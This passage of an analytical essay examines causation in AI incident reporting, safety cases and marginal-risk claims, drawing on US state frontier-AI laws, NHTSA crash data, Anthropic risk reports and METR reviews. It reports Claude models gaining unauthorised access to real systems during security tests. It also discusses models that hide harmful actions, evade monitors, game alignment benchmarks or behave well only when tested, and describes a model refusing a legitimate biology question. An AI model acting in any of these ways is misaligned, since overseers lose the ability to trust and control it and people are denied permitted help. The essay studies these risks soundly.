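Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used a stricter definition to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. Under its 2023 framework, a harm counts as an AI harm if analysts can link it "directly" to a consequence of an AI system's behaviour. They consider the link clear if the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently, which is a weaker version of the but-for test. If another driver ran into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash would pass NHTSA's test but fail CSET's.

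CSET can be stricter because its analysts sort incidents that are already public. If they exclude a case, others can still read the original entry.

### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical definitions of a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's definition is in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. New York's is in the amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), and Illinois's is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The causal wording differs between the four kinds of incident that each definition covers.

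| Incident | Causal wording | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | "results in" | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | "causing" | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | "materially contribute" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | None | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

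None of the three laws defines "materially contribute". The US Supreme Court held in *Burrage* that "results from" in a drug statute required but-for causation. A state court might read "results in" the same way, although *Burrage* concerned a long prison sentence, whereas a developer who fails to report faces only a civil penalty.

Suppose thieves steal a frontier model and let it attack hospital computers unsupervised, and one patient dies. The thieves also had a freely available model that would have done the same damage. On a but-for reading, the theft did not "result in" the death, and the developer need not report it. If the attack had killed 60 people, the developer would probably have to report it, because the looser phrase "materially contribute" would apply. It seems odd to require a closer causal link for the smaller harm, and nothing suggests that the legislators intended this.

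Only the deception category can cover a near miss. The Hugging Face break-in, which apparently injured nobody, would most easily fall under it, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The exception for evaluations covers those designed to elicit deception. This one measured how well the models could exploit software, so OpenAI could not rely on the exception merely because its agents were being tested.

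The laws also have different deadlines. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets the same limit, or 72 hours from the developer's own determination. If someone dies after a loss of control, the developer must reasonably believe that the loss of control *caused* the death, not just that the two happened together. A California developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it has worked out the cause.

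### The clause New York removed

New York first passed a much more demanding definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a critical harm was one that a developer's use, storage or release of a model "caused or materially enabled". If a person had inflicted the harm, three further conditions applied:

1. The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.
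2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. A different design, better security or other safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, points out that these conditions are cumulative. They also mix different kinds of causation. The first concerns factual causation, the second is a test of legal causation, and the third is close to a but-for test with a safer system as the baseline. The original act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, but the lawyers in the Key Largo case were still arguing over such questions six years after the crash.

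The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the clause but keeps a milder provision from the original, under which a developer may still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. Developers can use this provision to defend themselves, but it doesn't exempt them from reporting. The main sections of Illinois's law have no such provision, though nothing there seems to stop a developer from making the same argument.

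The original act also covered incidents that had hurt nobody, such as a theft of weights or the failure of a critical control, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. Under the amended act, a developer that discovers a theft of weights before anyone has been hurt generally does not have to report it, so the amendment did not make reporting broader overall. Amendments to California's bill similarly narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

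### The missed tumour under each rule

The next table covers two versions of the tumour story. In the first, the tool fails to flag a treatable tumour and the radiologist never opens the list. In the other, the tumour was already untreatable. Several of the rules don't cover hospital software or a single death, so the answers concern only the rules' causal wording.

| Rule | Operative words | Missed flag, unopened list | Untreatable tumour |
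|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | "engaged" | Report | Report |
| AI Incident Database | "implicated" | Include, if someone alleges it | Include, if someone alleges it |
| US medical device rules | "may have been a factor" | Report | No report, once a doctor reasonably rules the tool out |
| OECD definition | "directly or indirectly" | Probably an incident, through the hospital's use of the tool | Not an incident |
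| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly", "reasonable likelihood" | Unclear | No report, once the provider knows |
| State laws, catastrophic risk | "materially contribute" | Probably report | No report |
| CSET | "directly linked" | Probably exclude | Exclude |
| State laws, theft or loss of control | "results in", "causing" | No report, on a but-for reading | No report |

The EU answer is unclear because nobody acted on the tool's output. In Standard Intelligence's example, the physician relied on a wrong analysis, but here the radiologist never looked at the scan, so the provider could argue that the causal chain from the tool to the death was incomplete. A regulator could reply that the hospital relied on the list, so the missing flag was one reason nobody examined the scan.

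Whether a provider must report also depends on what it knows. Suppose it learns that the tool missed a treatable tumour, and that radiologists at this hospital open the list on 70 per cent of days. A radiologist would then have had roughly a 70 per cent chance of seeing a flag, which is surely a reasonable likelihood, so the provider should report. If it first learns that nobody opened the list that day, a but-for reading of "causal link" would excuse it from reporting. A provider that expects to find such an excuse has a reason to investigate before it reports.

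### When both parties can stay silent

If a rule required reports only from parties whose conduct was a but-for cause of the death, neither the tool's maker nor the hospital would have to report it. The regulator would never hear about the bad threshold, even if it was killing patients at other hospitals.

In a lawsuit, the other side can challenge a claim that something else was sufficient to cause the harm. When a company decides not to report an incident, usually nobody contradicts it, and regulators can't easily check a decision they don't know about. This is a strong argument for requiring reports even when the causal link is weak. NHTSA explained in a 2026 notice that its crash reports contain basic information "sufficient for NHTSA to identify those crashes warranting follow-up". For that purpose, failing to report a crash the system caused could do much more harm than reporting one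 it didn't cause.

### Counts of reports are not counts of harms

The drawback of a weak trigger is that people add up the reports and treat the total as the damage the technology has done. In 2023 the Washington Post headlined an analysis of NHTSA's data "17 fatalities, 736 crashes: The shocking toll of Tesla's Autopilot". "Toll" implies that Autopilot caused those deaths and crashes, but the data showed only that it had been in use. The same trigger requires a company to report a crash even when another driver hit a Tesla that was working properly.

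Some crashes will happen while any driver-assistance system is switched on, because crashes also happen without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a system for a billion miles on roads where ordinary drivers have one reportable crash every 2 million miles.

| Effect of the system | Reported crashes |
|---|---|
| Prevents a fifth of crashes | 400 |
| Makes no difference | 500 |
| Adds a fifth | 600 |

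A reader who sees only the figure of 400 may conclude that the system caused 400 crashes, when it prevented 100. Estimating the system's effect requires the number of miles driven with it and the crash rate of similar cars on similar roads without it.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem and others. In NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. But Tesla had many cars with the feature on the road, and those cars sent crash data to the company automatically. A maker that learns of crashes mainly from customers' complaints will report fewer of them, even if its system is worse. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for how many cars each company had or how far people drove them.

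Even changes in the number of reports over time can mislead. Earlier versions of the order required companies to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only trigger was that a vehicle was towed away. Since June 2025 that trigger has applied only to automated driving systems, so a fall in driver-assistance reports after that date need not mean safer roads. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. Two companies may report the same crash, and each update repeats the full report, so anyone counting crashes has to remove the duplicates first.

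The reports are still useful. They led investigators to particular crashes, and a sudden cluster of similar crashes can reveal a defect. But a raw total of reports can't show how many crashes a system caused.

### What a report could record

It would be better to keep the trigger low and have the report record what others would need to judge causation later. California, New York and Illinois require little more than the date, a short statement of what happened and the reasons it qualifies as an incident. NHTSA's form has a useful field for what data are available, but companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, the narrative, and whether the car was being used in the conditions its system was designed for. The last item was one of the main issues in the Key Largo case.

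A fuller report on the missed tumour might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alleged defect | Alert threshold of 0.8; this scan scored 0.7 |
| Baseline | Threshold of 0.6, chosen from earlier test data without this patient |
| Effect of repairing the defect alone | None, because the list stayed unopened |
| Other factors that were enough alone | The radiologist did not open the list |
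| Effect of correcting both | The patient would probably have lived |
| Evidence kept | Scan, score, software version, record of when staff opened the list |
| Confidence | 95 per cent that the list stayed unopened; 70 per cent that treatment would have worked |

With these entries, a court could apply the but-for test or the NESS test. A regulator could see that the threshold needs attention even though fixing it would not have saved this patient. A researcher could count deaths with one sufficient cause separately from deaths with two. The maker may not know whether anyone opened the list, and the hospital may not know the score. Each could report its own part and cite the other's report, as NHTSA encourages two companies to do when they report the same crash.

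Existing proposals cover parts of this, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to describe the chain of events that led to a serious incident and to analyze its root causes, covering the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The code doesn't require them to name a baseline or to say whether another factor would have been enough by itself to cause the incident. The phrase "root cause" may even lead them to pick one cause, as Exponent did for the Cruise robotaxi even though correcting either of two errors would have kept the car still.

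*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. To replay an incident, investigators would also need the model version, the saved state of the environment and the random seed. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that quickly patches a dangerous model should therefore keep a copy of the old one.

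A report could easily include the company's confidence in a causal link, and the Australian investigators' practice suggests how. The company could give a probability instead of deciding whether a link is "likely", and readers could then apply the threshold that suits their purpose. Early estimates will often be wrong, so the company should also have to correct them. NHTSA requires monthly updates when a company has materially new information for certain fields. The three state laws provide only that a developer "may" amend its report.

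All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so few outsiders will see them. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If the summaries contain only totals, readers are likely to treat them as they treated the Autopilot figures. The agencies could avoid that by publishing how many incidents would not have happened without the AI system, how many had another sufficient cause, and how many are still unexplained.

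## What overdetermination does to safety cases and claims of marginal risk

A safety case is a structured argument, made before an incident and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write them since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Some AI companies now publish risk reports that serve a similar purpose. When several factors are each enough to cause a harm, or each enough to prevent it, the writer of a safety case can easily overstate what a repair would achieve or credit the wrong safeguard for a good record.

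### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down to the failures that could produce it. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means all are needed. When the hospital relies on the tool's list, the patient's death is above an OR gate that joins the missed flag (A) and the unopened list (R). When the radiologist reads every scan, the death is above an AND gate instead.

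A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The OR gate has two, {A} and {R}, and the AND gate has only {A, R}. Suppose the hospital keeps its list but asks a second doctor to check it too. The cut sets become {A} and {R, S}, where S is the second doctor's failure to check the list. This protects against one careless reader, but the tool can still cause a death by itself.

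Like the sets used in the NESS test, a minimal cut set is sufficient for the harm and contains nothing superfluous, but it lists failures that could happen rather than conditions that did. After a death, an investigator can identify every minimal cut set whose failures all occurred, and each failure in those sets counts as a cause.

The match is imperfect because analysts usually leave normal conditions, such as a treatable tumour, out of the tree, and an ordinary fault tree doesn't record the order of events. For example, "the agent wipes the database" and "the disk fails" are both cut sets for lost data, but an investigator couldn't learn from the tree that the agent wiped the database before the disk failed.

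### How many deaths a repair would prevent

Suppose the hospital relies on the list, the tool misses 5 per cent of treatable tumours, and the list stays unopened 10 per cent of the time, independently of what the tool does. The probability that a patient with such a tumour dies is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

| What failed | Probability | Deaths per 10,000 patients | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
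| The tool only | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 450 | 31% |
| The radiologist only | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 950 | 66% |
| Both | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 50 | 3% |

A perfect tool would prevent 450 of the 1,450 deaths, or 31 per cent. Making sure someone always opens the list would prevent 66 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent are overdetermined, so preventing them would take both repairs.

The tool missed the tumour in 500 of the deaths, or 34 per cent. Safety engineers measure a failure's importance in two ways. Fussell–Vesely importance, which follows the NESS test, is the share of accidents in which some cut set containing the failure occurred, here 34 per cent. Criticality importance, which follows the but-for test, is the share in which the failure was decisive, here 31 per cent. A safety case that claims a benefit from a repair needs criticality importance.

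The two figures are close only because both failures are rare. If the list stayed unopened half the time, a perfect tool would save only half of the patients whose tumours the current tool misses. Repairing the tool also saves more patients if the hospital has already made sure that someone opens the list (500) than if the hospital changes nothing (450).

### When one fault causes both failures

These figures assume that the failures are independent. But a network outage could stop both the tool from receiving a scan and the radiologist from opening the list. Suppose each failure is as common as before, but outages make both happen in 400 of every 10,000 cases instead of 50.

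| | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool fails | 450 | 100 |
| Only the radiologist fails | 950 | 600 |
| Both fail | 50 | 400 |
| Deaths if the hospital relies on the list | 1,450 | 1,100 |
| Deaths if either safeguard is enough | 50 | 400 |

Where the hospital relies on the list, there are fewer deaths, because more of the failures affect the same patients. But a tool that never missed a tumour, even during an outage, would now prevent only 100 of the 1,100 deaths, or 9 per cent. Preventing the outages would save 400 patients. If the shared cause is the tool, because radiologists gave up on the list after too many missed tumours, repairing the tool could prevent 500 deaths, or 45 per cent.

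A shared cause of failure is much more dangerous when either safeguard alone is enough to prevent the harm. In this example, the shared cause might be a blurred scan that defeats both the tool and the radiologist, and it multiplies the deaths by eight. A safety case that multiplied 0.05 by 0.10, which assumes the two fail independently, would have given an estimate of 50 deaths. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant had many backup generators, but one tsunami disabled nearly all of them. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another should expect some common-cause failures, since both copies may miss the same errors.

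### Safe for two reasons

Safety can be overdetermined as well. Suppose an AI model is too weak to do serious damage, and its developer also has safeguards that would stop it if it tried. Either is enough, so

no harm = weak model OR working safeguards

This has the same form as the OR gate in the tumour story. If both are true, neither is a but-for cause of the good record, so the record would look the same even if the safeguards were broken.

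Let *c* be the probability that, in any one use, the model attempts something harmful that it is capable of completing, and *f* the probability that the safeguards miss the attempt. The probability of no harm in *n* independent uses is

(1 − *cf*)ⁿ

After *n* uses without harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that *cf* is below about 3/*n*, so three million harmless uses put *cf* below about one in a million. This limits only the product, so if *c* is itself one in a million, *f* could still be 1, which means that the safeguards never work.

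Engineers have made this mistake with aircraft. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in mid-air and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The hazard had been in the design for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case.

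### What METR gave the credit to

Anthropic's risk reports combine several reasons for thinking its models are safe. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) reviewed Claude Opus 4's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being detected. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

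The claims share a cause of failure, even though they look like separate layers of protection. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. A model that can hide what it is doing can also pass alignment tests and avoid monitoring. Multiplying the claims' probabilities of failure would therefore understate the risk, as it did for the blurred scan.

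METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

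So METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but disagree about the reason for it, and the reason matters for the next model. If safeguards keep the risk low, a stronger model may still be safe behind them, but if the risk is low because the model is weak, the rating will stop holding as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do, although it thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate long research projects fully and reliably. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

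METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about another danger, that AI might automate research too fast for anyone to manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A safety case can have a true conclusion and still fail because its evidence is inadequate. In an earlier review from May, METR (2026) agreed that the research-automation risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Its own tests of the model helped persuade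 it, as did the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

### Safeguards that were missing

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations with Claude. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had not noticed the gap, and revised a past risk rating for the worse once it did. If none of those conversations helped anyone build a weapon, the filters were not the reason. The contractors may not have been trying to build one, or the models may not have been much use. In either case, nobody could have told from the outcomes alone that a safeguard was missing.

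Whether there are "no known incidents" also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in July. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were assembling material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass, and found nothing else as serious. That result is much stronger evidence than the absence of known incidents before July, which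 was mainly due to nobody having checked.

### Testing one protection at a time

To find out which protection is doing the work, a developer has to remove one and see whether the other holds.

| Test | What the developer changes | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing | At least one protection held |
| Capability test | Switches the safeguards off, in isolation | The model is too weak |
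| Safeguard test | Has experts or a stronger model supply the attack | The safeguards work |

Safety engineers routinely do the last of these with emergency equipment. They start a backup fire pump every month, because a year without a fire doesn't show whether the pump works. An AI monitor can be tested in a similar way, by planting harmful actions in the logs and counting how many it catches. If it catches all of 300, one can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of actions like the planted ones. A model with strong covert abilities might behave quite differently from the planted examples, so the people who design them need to be at least as good as the model at finding ways to evade the monitor. METR has begun to collect this kind of evidence, and METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers directly tested Anthropic's monitoring.

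A third possible reason for safety is that the model doesn't try to do harm, even though it could and nothing would stop it. This is harder to test, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. The four security incidents tested this by accident, since the models had the skill, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the isolation had failed. But Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so the incidents are weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real system.

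Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to know whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A useful start would be for every risk report to give two extra ratings, one for the risk if the capability claim is wrong and one for the risk if the safeguards fail. Readers could then see whether a "low" risk rating depends on both the capability claim and the safeguards, or on only one of them.

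### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it:

marginal risk = P(harm if released) − P(harm if not released)

This applies the but-for test before release, so it needs a counterfactual baseline. Developers and legislators have chosen quite different baselines.

| Rule | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Any other means of carrying out the threat |
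| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), for biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Reflection AI's assessment of Beam (2026) | Comparable open-weight models |
| California's SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models |

Meta's strictest threshold applied to models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Read literally, this threshold is very hard to meet, because a model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if an adequate substitute exists anywhere. Meta also had a lower threshold for models that gave significant help but not enough to enable a scenario.

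Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies what the company calls a marginal risk framework to Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. It rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam doesn't materially expand these threats relative to comparable open-weight models. A dangerous model would get the same rating if the comparable models were equally dangerous.

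Such comparisons are worth making. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists. It also warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow. People can fine-tune an open model and weaken its protections, so the model they eventually use may differ from the one the developer compared.

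Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival behaves worse. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed this if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's August report now gives both the absolute and the marginal risk, which Mowshowitz welcomes.

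Under California's SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model reveals if the public can already get much the same information from something *other than a foundation model*. A developer's marginal risk under the law is therefore lower if the same information is in a library book, but not if it is available only from a rival's chatbot. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has nearly the same effect, since the public had no comparable chatbots then.

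### What the uplift trials measured

An uplift trial tests marginal risk by giving some people an AI system and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how well the two groups do. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of task.

Anthropic ran a small trial in 2025 on planning tasks related to biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without, and participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

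Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The relative-risk formula used for the chatbot cases implies that about three quarters of their correct answers would have been wrong without the models. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone, so the novices weren't using them to their full potential.

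The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks in summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further through them, and a later pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

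This result does not rule out uplift. With only nine successes in total, the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

The laboratory trial also helps to separate the effect of model weakness from that of safeguards. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so classifiers could not have limited the novices. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models do better. At least part of the protection therefore came from a weakness that has since diminished. In the computer-based trial,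 where the models' ordinary safeguards were in place, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. Neither finding supports relying on 2025 safeguards for a 2026 model.

Overdetermination limits what we can infer from these trials about any one company. In both of the larger trials, participants with AI could switch between several developers' models, and the comparison group had none. The trials therefore measured the effect of having *some* good model. If one developer had withdrawn its models, participants could probably have done nearly as well with the others. Reflection's small trial of Beam instead compared it with a rival open model, Kimi K3. That design is right for measuring what Beam adds, but it can't measure how much danger Beam and Kimi K3 create together.

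### When every developer points to the others

Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success without AI and a 10 per cent chance with one or more of three equally capable models, each made by a different company. All three companies release their models. Each can truthfully say that its release made no difference, because the attacker would still have had the other two. The three marginal risks add up to zero, but together the companies have raised the risk by 8 percentage points.

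The problem remains if the companies release one after another. The first company adds all 8 points, and the others add nothing. The first may also argue that a rival was about to release anyway, so its own release only brought the danger forward by a few months. If the rival is making the same argument, each company is using the other's plans to excuse its own release.

A moving baseline can also hide a steady rise in risk. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each raising the attacker's chance by 0.8 points over the model before. Each release might be judged a negligible addition to what is already available, yet the total rise is again 8 points. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would reveal it.

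The reply is that a company can decide only about its own model. If two equivalents are already available and no one can recall them, withholding the third protects nobody and denies people its benefits. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, gives a small example. The researcher asked several models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all the others answered, one of them for five cents, so the refusal inconvenienced a scientist without keeping the information from anyone.

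As advice for a single decision, this seems right, but it is easy to apply too generously. The marginal risk is zero only if the substitutes are certain to be available to the attacker and just as good. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they won't be, because a rival tightens its filters or a government withdraws its model, then releasing a third model adds

0.10 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points

The release can also give rivals with clauses like OpenAI's or Anthropic's a reason to lower their own safeguards, and each extra source makes it harder for anyone to restrict access later. These effects belong in P(harm if released), though a company has little incentive to look for them.

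### The three releases under the NESS test

Now suppose the attack happens, and the logs show that the attacker used only the first company's model. That company's release is a cause, even though its marginal risk may have been zero, because it is a necessary element of a sufficient set that also contains the attacker's intentions and use of the model. The other two releases are not causes because the attacker didn't use those models. They are like poison that never took effect because the victim was shot first. If the attacker had used all three models, and each had provided all the help needed, all three releases would be causes.

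The objection to marginal risk is therefore correct about responsibility. "They could have got it elsewhere" doesn't show that a company played no part in an attack. But the NESS test can't replace marginal risk for deciding whether to release a model, because applying it requires knowing which model the attacker used, and before release there is no attack to examine. And if a company withheld its model just to avoid being a cause, the attacker would use the second company's model and the victims would be no better off.

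The 8 points matter to someone who can decide about all three releases at once, such as a regulator, or the companies themselves if they can make a binding agreement. Their baseline should be a world in which none of the three models is available. SB 53 comes close to this baseline because it does not count other foundation models as alternative sources. The courts that Wright describes similarly distinguish innocent from wrongful alternative causes.
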